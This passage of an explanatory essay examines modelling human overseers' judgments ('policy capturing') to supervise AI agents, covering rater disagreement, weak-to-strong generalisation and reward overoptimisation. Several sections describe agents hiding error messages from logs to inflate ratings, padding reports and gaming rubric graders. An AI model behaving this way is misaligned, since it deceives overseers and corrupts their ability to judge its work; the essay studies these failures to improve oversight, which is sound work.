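| B (short) | 1 | −2 | −3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C (medium) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

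The pooled formula correlates at .75 with the ratings of the three raters in the majority and at .08 with those of the two in the minority. If scores are normally distributed, it ranks two answers the same way the minority does about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

It also picks answer C, which is nobody's favourite. C is a sensible compromise if all five people have to use the same answer, but it is worse for all of them if each could have their own. Averaging helped with Goldberg's psychologists because each patient had a correct diagnosis. There may be no correct length for an answer, in which case averaging out the overseers' differences removes what they asked for.

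### Grouping judges by their policies

The Air Force researchers who developed policy capturing also had to deal with judges who disagreed. Their method was JAN, short for "judgment analysis". According to recollections that the Brunswik Society collected, James Naylor and Robert Wherry used it in 1965 to group raters by their fitted policies, and Naylor insisted that the name belonged to this grouping technique and not to policy capturing in general. Houston and Duff (1976), in *Capturing Hiring Policies of School Personnel*, describe the steps:

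1. Fit a separate regression to each judge's ratings, and calculate how much of the variance in all the ratings these equations explain together.
2. Find the two judges with the most similar equations, replace the two equations with a joint one, and record how much explained variance is lost.
3. Repeat until a single equation covers everyone.
4. Look for the merger at which the loss becomes large, and keep the groups that existed just before it.

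For the five overseers above, the first three mergers leave the explained variance at 100%, because they combine people with identical policies. The last merger cuts it to 23%, so the method correctly finds two groups.

In *Selecting a Harem*, which explains policy capturing through a fable about a king, Christal (1967) recommends fitting one equation to the judges' average rating if they agree well. If they don't, Christal recommends looking for groups that agree internally, describing each group's policy, and having the groups settle their differences.

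In Christal's main example, the judges did agree. The Air Force used a board of 22 colonels to decide what rank of officer each of its jobs required. Five of them independently rated each of 3,575 sample jobs. Agreement was high (.92), and no colonel was strongly biased for or against a particular command or type of job. Christal's team spent eight months testing nearly 200 possible cues and settled on a nine-cue formula whose scores correlated at .92 with the board's ratings. The plan was to use the formula for all the other jobs. But five of the nine cues were themselves ratings by less senior officers, so extending the board's judgment still took a lot of human work.

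Houston and Duff's own example shows how easily these methods can mislead. Four school officials ranked 52 teachers using 32 cues, and equations fitted to their rankings explained about 90% of the variance. Houston and Duff took this as evidence of a clear policy. But with 32 cues and only 52 teachers, a regression would explain about 63% of the variance on average even if the rankings were random.

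A much larger study is Rotundo and Sackett's *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance*. The researchers asked 504 managers in 15 organisations to rate imaginary employees from descriptions of how well they did their tasks, how much they helped the organisation in other ways ("citizenship"), and how much harm they did, for instance by fighting with coworkers. After fitting a regression to each manager's ratings of 32 profiles, they sorted the managers into three groups:

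| What the group weighted most | Managers | Tasks | Citizenship | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 54 | .67 | .19 | −.36 |
| Harm | 33 | .30 | .22 | −.68 |
| Both about equally | 417 | .50 | .31 | −.53 |

Organisation did not explain the managers' weights and, with a few scattered exceptions, neither did age, sex, education or experience. So a developer who recruits raters from many backgrounds may still miss a policy, and should also compare the raters' fitted weights.

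The groups were also more alike than they look. Because the cues were uncorrelated, we can calculate how closely the groups' formulas agree. The largest group's formula correlates at .94 with each of the others, and the two small groups' formulas correlate at .80 with each other. Raters in all the groups wanted good work and disliked harm, differing only in how strongly. Pooling does far more damage when raters disagree about whether a cue is good or bad, as the five overseers did about length.

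Some of the apparent disagreement was probably noise. A weight fitted to 32 ratings with this much scatter has a standard error of about .11, close to the weights' standard deviations across managers (.11 to .13). Rotundo and Sackett's tests did find real variation in most of the weights. But a clustering algorithm will divide people into groups even if they differ only by chance, so a developer should check that raters stay in the same group when they rate a new set of cases.

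### Letting the models vote

Another option is to model each person separately and combine the predictions. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022), the developer decides who should judge a question, such as whether an online comment is toxic, by allotting jury seats to people with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats at random with people from the dataset who match, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times with different jurors and reports the median of the averages.

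The developer can change the jury without collecting new ratings. Giving the two raters who prefer brevity three of the five seats would change the average weight on length from +.4 to −.4. In a field evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications. That percentage doesn't measure whether the new classifications were better, since the method is meant for questions on which people disagree about the right answer.

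*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea to a service that delivers donated food. Sending food to the nearest organisation is efficient, but may neglect the people who need it most. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's employees each built a model of how they would choose a recipient. For every donation, the models ranked the possible recipients and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count, in which each ranking gives an option one point for every option below it. Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of the food. Participants' confidence is only modest evidence that their models were accurate, because people often misdescribe how they make judgments.

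Voting and averaging can give different results even with the same models. In a Borda count, the five overseers would give A six points, C five and B four, so the majority's favourite wins instead of the compromise. A vote ignores how strongly people feel, while averaging scores gives extra influence to anyone who uses the ends of the scale more often than others. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) describe a more general framework, with a reward function for each group of stakeholders and a choice of "compromise functions" to combine them. Someone still has to choose the function, and that choice can decide the outcome.

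The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of research on public participation in AI, warns that algorithmic proxies for stakeholders have significant potential drawbacks. One drawback of having models vote is that the people they represent never hear each other's reasons, so they have no chance to change their minds.

### How much to pool

Individual models also need a lot of data from each overseer, because they can't draw on everyone's ratings as a pooled formula can. Some of those ratings may mean little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who must rate a routine exchange, such as a greeting, produce a number because the task requires one. When answers have mixed strengths and weaknesses, people judge by whichever quality stands out to them. Two raters may then seem to disagree about length when only one of them noticed it. Letting raters answer "unsure"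 would remove some of this noise, and having them rate the same cases again would show how much remains.

A developer doesn't have to choose between one formula and many. Movva and colleagues started with the pooled weights and adjusted them for each annotator as evidence accumulated. If a weight varies across people with standard deviation τ, and the estimate from one person's ratings has standard error s, the best mixture gives that person's own estimate a share of about

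τ² / (τ² + s²)

and the pooled weight the rest. In Community Alignment, annotators differed most over whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists (τ = .42). Lists were much more popular overall, but the researchers estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. If s is also .42, an annotator's own ratings get half the say. For the next most divisive feature (τ = .22), they get only 22%.

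After 16 conversations with an annotator, adjusting the weight on paragraphs improved predictions by only about 1%, on a measure of how well the model separates the two possible choices. Movva and colleagues deliberately adjusted only a harmless matter of style. Doing the same for political opinions might predict choices better, but could also give people an AI that tells them what they already believe.

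For other disagreements, the developer should first find out what they are about. If two overseers differ on whether admitted problems are a bad sign, an audit of the agents' work can settle the question, and a vote or an average is a poor substitute. If they differ on how much detail a customer should get, they may want different things. Houston and Duff thought one of JAN's best features was that judges in this position met to argue about the ranking of actual cases rather than about weights. The fitted policies can help pick the cases. Answers A, B and C would be a good start for the five overseers, because discussing which one to send, and to whom, would bring out a disagreement that the pooled formula hides.

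## Can a captured policy supervise work its overseers could not judge themselves?

A developer's overseers may judge a kind of report well but have time to read only three hundred of ten thousand. Other work may be so difficult that they would judge it badly however long they spent on it. Nearly all the evidence for replacing judges with captured policies concerns the first problem, the shortage of time.

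The psychologists, students and loan officers in those studies judged the same kinds of cases that researchers later used to test the models of them. The models improved on the judges by removing inconsistency. Their accuracy was G·R_e, which depends on the judge's weights and on how well the cues predict outcomes, and neither improves when the task gets harder. On ordinary coding tasks, the overseer in the three-cue example had a G of .62 and an R_e of .80, which gave the captured policy an accuracy of about .50. If the agents move on to tasks whose bugs appear only after months of use, test logs would then be a much weaker guide to the quality of the work. If R_e fell to .40, accuracy would fall to about .25. The captured policy would still score every report, and the drop in accuracy would not be visible in the scores.

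Removing inconsistency can still help if overseers know a little about the harder cases, as it did for the southern cities in the temperature experiment by Hardy and colleagues. But the researchers fitted those formulas to people's estimates for such cities, and the estimates contained some information. If overseers' ratings of difficult work are unrelated to its quality, applying their weights more consistently can't help. A model could then outperform the overseers only by using knowledge from another source.

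### A predicted judge that beats real judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) captured the policies of New York City bail judges on a scale Goldberg could not have managed. They mainly wanted to compare the judges with an algorithm that predicts which defendants will commit a crime if released before trial (in the New York data, "crime" mostly means failing to return to court). They also trained an algorithm, the "predicted judge", to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts of each case. It used no data on whether released defendants went on to commit a crime.

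This was hard to test because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers started with defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, since their behaviour after release was on record. They then simulated jailing some of these defendants, beginning with those the predicted judge was most likely to jail, and compared the fall in crime with what stricter judges had achieved.

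The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth, and crime was 9.9% lower. With the same increase in jailing, the predicted judge would have cut crime by 13.4%. It could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction by jailing only 4.7 points more. This improvement over the judges was roughly half of what the algorithm trained on crime could have achieved.

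Some of this gain could have come from averaging across many judges. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues built a separate model for each judge with at least 5,000 cases, and these models also outperformed the actual judges. The same pattern appeared in a national dataset of about 150,000 felony defendants. The researchers concluded that judges were responding to things outside the record, such as a defendant's demeanour in court, and that these responses mostly added noise.

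This repeats Goldberg's result with better data and a more flexible model. The judges treated low-risk defendants fairly consistently, but they jailed some high-risk defendants and released others who were just as risky. If harder cases make overseers less consistent, as they seem to have done here, a captured policy has more error to remove, but it still needs the overseers to be right on average.

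### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A model trained on the judgments of many weak judges can outperform every one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of online chess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500, which should earn it more than 90% of the points against a 1,000-rated opponent. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500.

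The models did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, a model makes each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that copies the experts in this way can't beat the best of them, in an idealised setting where every expert contributes equally to the data for every case. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always makes the most popular move.

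Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. A faithful copy of these players blunders 60% of the time, but a low-temperature model that always picks the most popular move never does. If the 60% all make the same blunder instead, the low-temperature model makes it every time.

Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players made it choose the best move, as judged by a strong chess program, 30% of the time instead of 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

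However, a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In support, they found that the stronger players' moves were less varied, although they could measure this only in positions that came up often, mainly near the beginning and end of games. They also state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

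Their theory covers another source of improvement, which is that experts know different things. Suppose one overseer understands security, another understands databases, and each guesses yes or no about the other's subject. Each is right about 75% of the time on an even mix of questions. On security questions, the pooled verdicts are also right 75% of the time, since half come from the expert and half are guesses. A model that gives the more common verdict on each type of question will be right about both subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls these two sources skill denoising and skill selection, and adds skill generalisation, where a model goes beyond the skills its sources showed. Denoising and selection can extend supervision beyond what any one overseer could do, but not beyond what the overseers know between them.

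Pooling judgments is also less reliable than average accuracy suggests. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of answering a hard yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But people could also average 55% because most of them are right about some questions and most are wrong about others. On the questions that most people get wrong, adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

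### Students that already know the subject

An AI that learned a great deal before it saw any ratings may need the overseers only to indicate what they want, not to teach it the subject. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human overseer. The small model labelled examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels.

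They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered. For example, suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, training has recovered half the gap.

The large models consistently did better than their supervisors. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks once the researchers added a training term that rewarded confident answers even when they contradicted the labels. Some of this gain presumably came from averaging out random errors in the labels. But no amount of averaging would make GPT-2's labels as accurate as GPT-3.5's, so most of the gain must have come from what GPT-4 had learned in its original training.

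The result was much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to policy capturing. Large models trained on a small model's labels usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, which in the example above would mean 63% instead of 60%.

Imitating an overseer can also conflict with outperforming one. Suppose an overseer's verdicts on code are right 80% of the time, and the mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving anything with tidy comments. The rule "approve code that works" agrees with 80% of the verdicts, while "approve code that this overseer would think works" could agree with nearly all of them. A capable student with enough examples will tend to learn the better-fitting rule, including the overseer's mistakes. A developer who chooses between captured policies by how well they predict new ratings will also prefer that rule. Burns and colleagues warned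 that this could be a bigger problem with human overseers than in their experiments, because human errors may be especially easy for models trained on human writing to predict.

Another approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, avoids unreliable labels by having overseers judge only the work they can judge well. The developer hopes that a model trained on those verdicts will also be right about harder work. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites 2024 research in which language models generalised from easy to hard questions in science and mathematics. Here too the models had probably learned much of the harder material beforehand. A developer can test the method on problems that overseers find difficult but whose answers are known, though this leaves some doubt about whether it works on problems whose answers nobody knows.

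### Facts that the overseer never sees

Overseers who are able to judge a piece of work may still misjudge it because part of it is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

This version of their example uses invented numbers. The installation works half the time. The overseer values a success at 10, a failure with a visible error at −5, a failure with a hidden error at −6 (because nobody knows to fix it), and no attempt at 0. When the log is empty, the overseer assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it never having tried. The overseer rates the log by its expected value.

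| What the agent does | True average value | Average rating if p = .1 | Average rating if p = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |

Hiding errors is worse than leaving them visible but gets a higher rating. The overseer would have to be more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure before rating the honest agent higher. This can happen even if the overseer is consistent and has the right values. A captured policy that predicted these ratings perfectly would still rate the agent that hides its errors above the honest one.

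Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent makes its work worse to make the quality of that work visible, such as by filling the log with details that the overseer would rather not read. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that maximises such ratings without doing the best possible work must show at least one of these two behaviours when compared with an agent that does the best work but gets lower ratings.

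Knowing what the overseer believes can help. If a developer knows that p is .1 and that not trying is worth 0, they can infer from a rating of −0.6 for an empty log that a hidden failure is worth −6 to the overseer. The developer can then score hidden failures correctly wherever the full record reveals them. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can infer only an average of what those two kinds of success are worth to the overseer. If the overseer objected strongly to suppressing errors, the developer could not tell from the ratings.

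Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches in four small simulations. Ordinary training on the ratings never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the simulated person's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the ratings did not fully determine what the person wanted, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

### Modelling what the overseer believed

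The earlier analysis describes a belief as a set of probabilities for everything the agent might have done, which nobody could write down for a long coding task. Lang and Forré propose a simpler description. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether code works or has a security hole, and they use two equations with the same weights:

true value = sum of (weight of each feature × how much of it is really there)

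rating = sum of (weight of each feature × how much of it the overseer thinks is there)

An ordinary captured policy has only one equation, which connects the ratings to whatever cues the researcher recorded. The difference is clearest in a simplified version of one of their examples, again with invented ratings. All four of these pieces of code work:

| Code | What is really there | What the overseer thinks is there | Rating |
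|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing else of note | Nothing else of note | 4 |
| B | Simplicity | Simplicity | 5 |
| C | A vulnerability | A vulnerability | −2 |
| D | A vulnerability | Nothing else of note | 4 |

A regression on the features the code actually has gives working code a weight of 4, simplicity a weight of 1 and vulnerabilities a weight of −3. The weight on vulnerabilities is a compromise between C and D, which both score 1. The belief model accounts for the overseer having missed the vulnerability in D, so it gives vulnerabilities a weight of −6 and scores D at −2, the same as C. This corrects the overseer's verdict on D using the overseer's own values, which is what a developer would want from a captured policy on work that overseers can't fully judge.

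Without C, the method fails because the overseer never noticed a vulnerability in A, B or D, so those ratings fit equally well whether the overseer hates vulnerabilities, ignores them or likes them. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean the differences between the scoring rules that remain possible. The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible piece of work can be built by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that overseers believed they saw. Overseers must catch some vulnerabilities, but not all of them. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill a gap. For example, if the developer already knows that overseers dislike two kinds of vulnerability equally, overseers only need to notice one kind.

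The difficult part is finding out what overseers believe. Ratings alone won't reveal this, because the overseer may have given D a 4 after missing the vulnerability or after noticing it and deciding it was harmless. This is a narrower form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from mistakes. As a practical approach, Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representation of the work as the list of features, and a second version of that model to imitate the overseer's understanding. The second version might be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable copy from its training. The developer would fit weights to the ratings using the second version, then apply those weights to the first.

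They describe this as preliminary and did not test it. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. The second version would then still represent the vulnerability in D, and the method would give the same answer as the ordinary regression. An earlier copy of a model may also miss different things than a person does. Asking overseers to note what they think the agent did, as well as how good it was, would provide some direct evidence for checking either version.

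### Letting an AI supply the cues

If overseers can't judge the work because they miss things in it, an AI assistant could look for those things and leave the overseers to decide how much they matter. The assistant would have the role that ballistics experts had in the Denver bullet study, but the overseers may have no way to check its findings.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can check an AI that they know is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, discussed each question with an AI, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI, which scored 75% by itself.

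Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. The researchers read the conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer, and found that many of these people had caught the AI contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from its replies. In other cases the AI had changed its answer. Catching contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another, and the models in the study were already old by 2025.

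The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its reasons, and half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. The list made no difference to accuracy overall (73% with it, 74% without). Experts had judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to be useful. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was still true in a later wave that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

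Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to establish much, but these scores suggest that seeing an AI's verdict may prevent capable people from finding its errors.

An earlier and more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that people did worse when they talked to the AI for longer. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. This is sensible while people know things the AI doesn't, but it doesn't help overseers judge work beyond their knowledge.

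People in these experiments answered factual questions, so the experiments don't directly test an arrangement in which an AI supplies cues and people weight them. They do show that a developer can't rely on the same overseers to catch bad cues. It would be safer to have specialists or automatic tests check a random sample of the assistant's findings, and to show overseers the findings without the assistant's overall opinion.

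The checks would also show how often the assistant's flags are correct, which the formula needs. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pieces of code have a vulnerability. The assistant flags 16 of these and 49 safe pieces, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct. If overseers think a vulnerability should lower the score by 6 points, a flag should lower it by about 1.5, because the overseers' weight applies to the vulnerability and not to the assistant's claim that there is one.

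People can give sensible weights only to things whose importance they understand. An overseer who has never heard of a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) can't say how many points to deduct for one. Someone would have to translate it into consequences, such as a 2% chance per year of losing customer data. That translation is a difficult judgment about outcomes, and if the assistant makes it, the overseers' weights have much less influence on the final score than they seem to.

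### When a rare fact should override the formula

Overseers sometimes notice a cue that the captured policy leaves out, such as a copied test log, which is an example of Meehl's "broken leg" cues. A developer might reasonably want to let them overrule the policy in those cases.

Whether this helps depends mostly on how often people wrongly think they have found a broken leg. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports contain a decisive fact of this kind, and the formula gets all 100 wrong but 80% of the others right. An overseer who reads every report notices 80 of the decisive facts, but also overrules the formula on 5% of the ordinary reports for no good reason.

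- On reports with a decisive fact, the overseer corrects 80 verdicts.
- On ordinary reports, the overseer makes 495 changes, which spoil 396 correct verdicts and happen to correct 99 wrong ones.

Overall, the overseer adds 217 errors. To break even, the overseer would have to overrule the formula on no more than about 1.3% of ordinary reports. But if missing a decisive fact is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, because the fact might be a serious security hole, the same careless overseer is well worth having.

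The best evidence on how people use the power to overrule an algorithm comes from bail courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation in each case and often overruled it. Some judges release more people than others, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by comparing lenient and strict judges, to whom the court assigned cases more or less at random.

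By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, their decisions raised the rate of misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error on that share is about 6 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 20%. But skill seems real and fairly stable, since judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated at .64 with that in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise.

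Angelova and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The skilled judges outperformed the algorithm's predictions of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than the predictions of theirs. In lens model terms, the skilled judges' residual knowledge outweighed their inconsistency. A captured policy would have improved on most of the judges but lost the residual knowledge of the best ones.

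Skilled judges were hard to identify in advance. They overruled the algorithm about as often as less skilled judges did, and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill, although former police officers were less likely to be skilled. The less skilled judges put too much weight on facts such as an out-of-state address, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime on release. In a survey, the skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

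Other studies Angelova and colleagues review are mostly discouraging too. Managers who often overruled a hiring test hired worse employees, and differences between patients mostly did not justify doctors' departures from guidelines for a heart condition. However, doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people, which may reflect expert knowledge.

In AI supervision, this is a reason not to give every overseer the same power to overrule a captured policy. A developer could let all of them flag exceptions, fully audit a random sample of the flagged reports, and then let only the overseers with a good record change the score. The audits should also include unflagged reports, so that the developer can estimate how many copied test logs everyone missed.

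## What happens when an AI is trained to score well on a captured policy?

Goldberg could test his formulas on patients who had no reason to adapt to them. When a developer trains an AI against a captured policy, the AI's outputs change until they score well, so the policy's accuracy on the old outputs may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

### Picking the best of a hundred

The mildest way to use a score is to have an agent attempt a task many times and keep the attempt that scores highest. With 100 attempts and normally distributed scores, the top score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If quality is normally distributed too, the expected gain in quality is about 2.5 standard deviations times the correlation between score and quality.

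In the lens model example, the erratic overseer's ratings correlated .47 with quality, and the captured policy's correlated .64. Choosing the top-rated of 100 attempts gains about 1.2 standard deviations of quality with the overseer's ratings and about 1.6 with the captured policy's. The overseer would have to rate about 1,900 attempts to gain 1.6.

The chosen attempt is still worse than its score suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the formula for a score that equals quality plus independent, normally distributed error. Each extra point of score brings r² points of quality on average, where r is the correlation between score and quality. With an r of .64, that is .41 points. This shortfall is harmless, because a higher score always means higher expected quality.

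### Adding a cue that has nothing to do with quality

Now suppose the agent has learned to pad its reports, some much more than others. The padding is unrelated to quality, but the overseer and the captured policy both score padded reports higher. The table shows what happens as padding adds more variation to the captured policy's scores, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. In the last column, padding also lowers quality slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation it adds to the score.

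| Variation added by padding | Captured policy's correlation with quality | Overseer's correlation with quality | Gain from the policy's best of 100 | Same gain if padding does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .64 | .47 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | .45 | .38 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | .29 | .27 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | .20 | .20 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

By the last row, the captured policy no longer has any advantage over the overseer, because random error hardly matters once most of the variation in scores comes from padding. If padding does even slight harm, the developer would do better to pick an attempt at random.

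Reinforcement learning can also change all the outputs at once. If every report grows by ten pages, the captured policy from the three-cue example raises every score by 20 points. The correlation between score and quality among the new reports is the same as before, so a developer who monitored only that correlation would notice nothing wrong.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure systematically. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the overseers. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

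They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero if the optimised AI produces every output with the same probability as the original did, and grows as the probabilities move apart. For picking the best of n outputs, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the large model's scores:

- best of n: gain = d(α − βd)
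- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Each method has its own α and β. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked when choosing the best of 100 samples, the whole gain would be lost when choosing the best of about five million. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n for quality to rise and then fall, but training can continue for as long as the developer chooses.

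Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because the AI's outputs moved away from those used to fit the reward model. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for more capable systems. The experiment also treats the large model's scores as correct, so it leaves out any mistakes human overseers would make.

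*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore increase optimisation only in proportion to ln M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

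This curve fitted the best attainable gains very well in their experiments, which again used a large reward model as the overseer. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most settings, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that each further gain takes many times more data.

### A few enormous errors

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the AI close to its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as the size increases.

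Suppose the original AI produces outputs scoring above t with probability 1/t³, so that scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. The trained AI produces an output scoring above 10,000 once in every 1,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. If those high scores are errors, the AI's work is hardly any better than before. If the probability were e^−t instead (an exponential tail), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10, and the penalty would discourage it.

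The proof shows that such an AI is possible, but not that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, and most tests suggested light tails. They proved that weakening the penalty lets quality rise indefinitely if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments is that the errors weren't independent of quality. One of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. In it, a score is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But a score of 4 or more comes from a mediocre output with a large positive error hundreds of times as often as from an excellent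 one, so a developer who selects strongly enough for high scores gets mediocre work.

Capping the score rules out enormous errors. In the three-cue example, the developer could stop awarding points for length after ten pages. But a cap does harm where real differences in value are enormous. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if they counted the same as moderate ones.

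### Is any score safe to maximise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy score unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the score while lowering the true value. The captured policy in the three-cue example is hackable because it ranks report A above report B, even though B's agent did the better work.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. A score that counts all three rooms equally can also be hackable if their true values differ. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning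 the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

If an AI can choose its actions at random in any proportions, a useful unhackable score must provably rank all possible behaviours exactly as the true value does. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose the score and the true value agree on which behaviours are best and worst. Suppose also that a third behaviour scores the same as doing the best thing 60% of the time and the worst thing otherwise, but has the same true value as doing the best thing only 40% of the time and the worst thing otherwise. An AI that does the best thing half the time and the worst thing the other half could then raise its score and lower its true value by switching to the third behaviour.

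Exceptions always exist when the AI has only a finite set of possible behaviours. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend restricting what the AI can do or how hard the developer optimises, and validating the trained AI before deployment. They also say their definition may be too strict, since a score can be hackable even if training never finds the bad behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy leaves the AI with a lower true reward than it started with.

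### Training against rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to answer medical and scientific questions. One LLM grader checked each answer against a rubric and supplied the reward. Three stronger LLMs checked some of the same answers, but their verdicts were not used in training.

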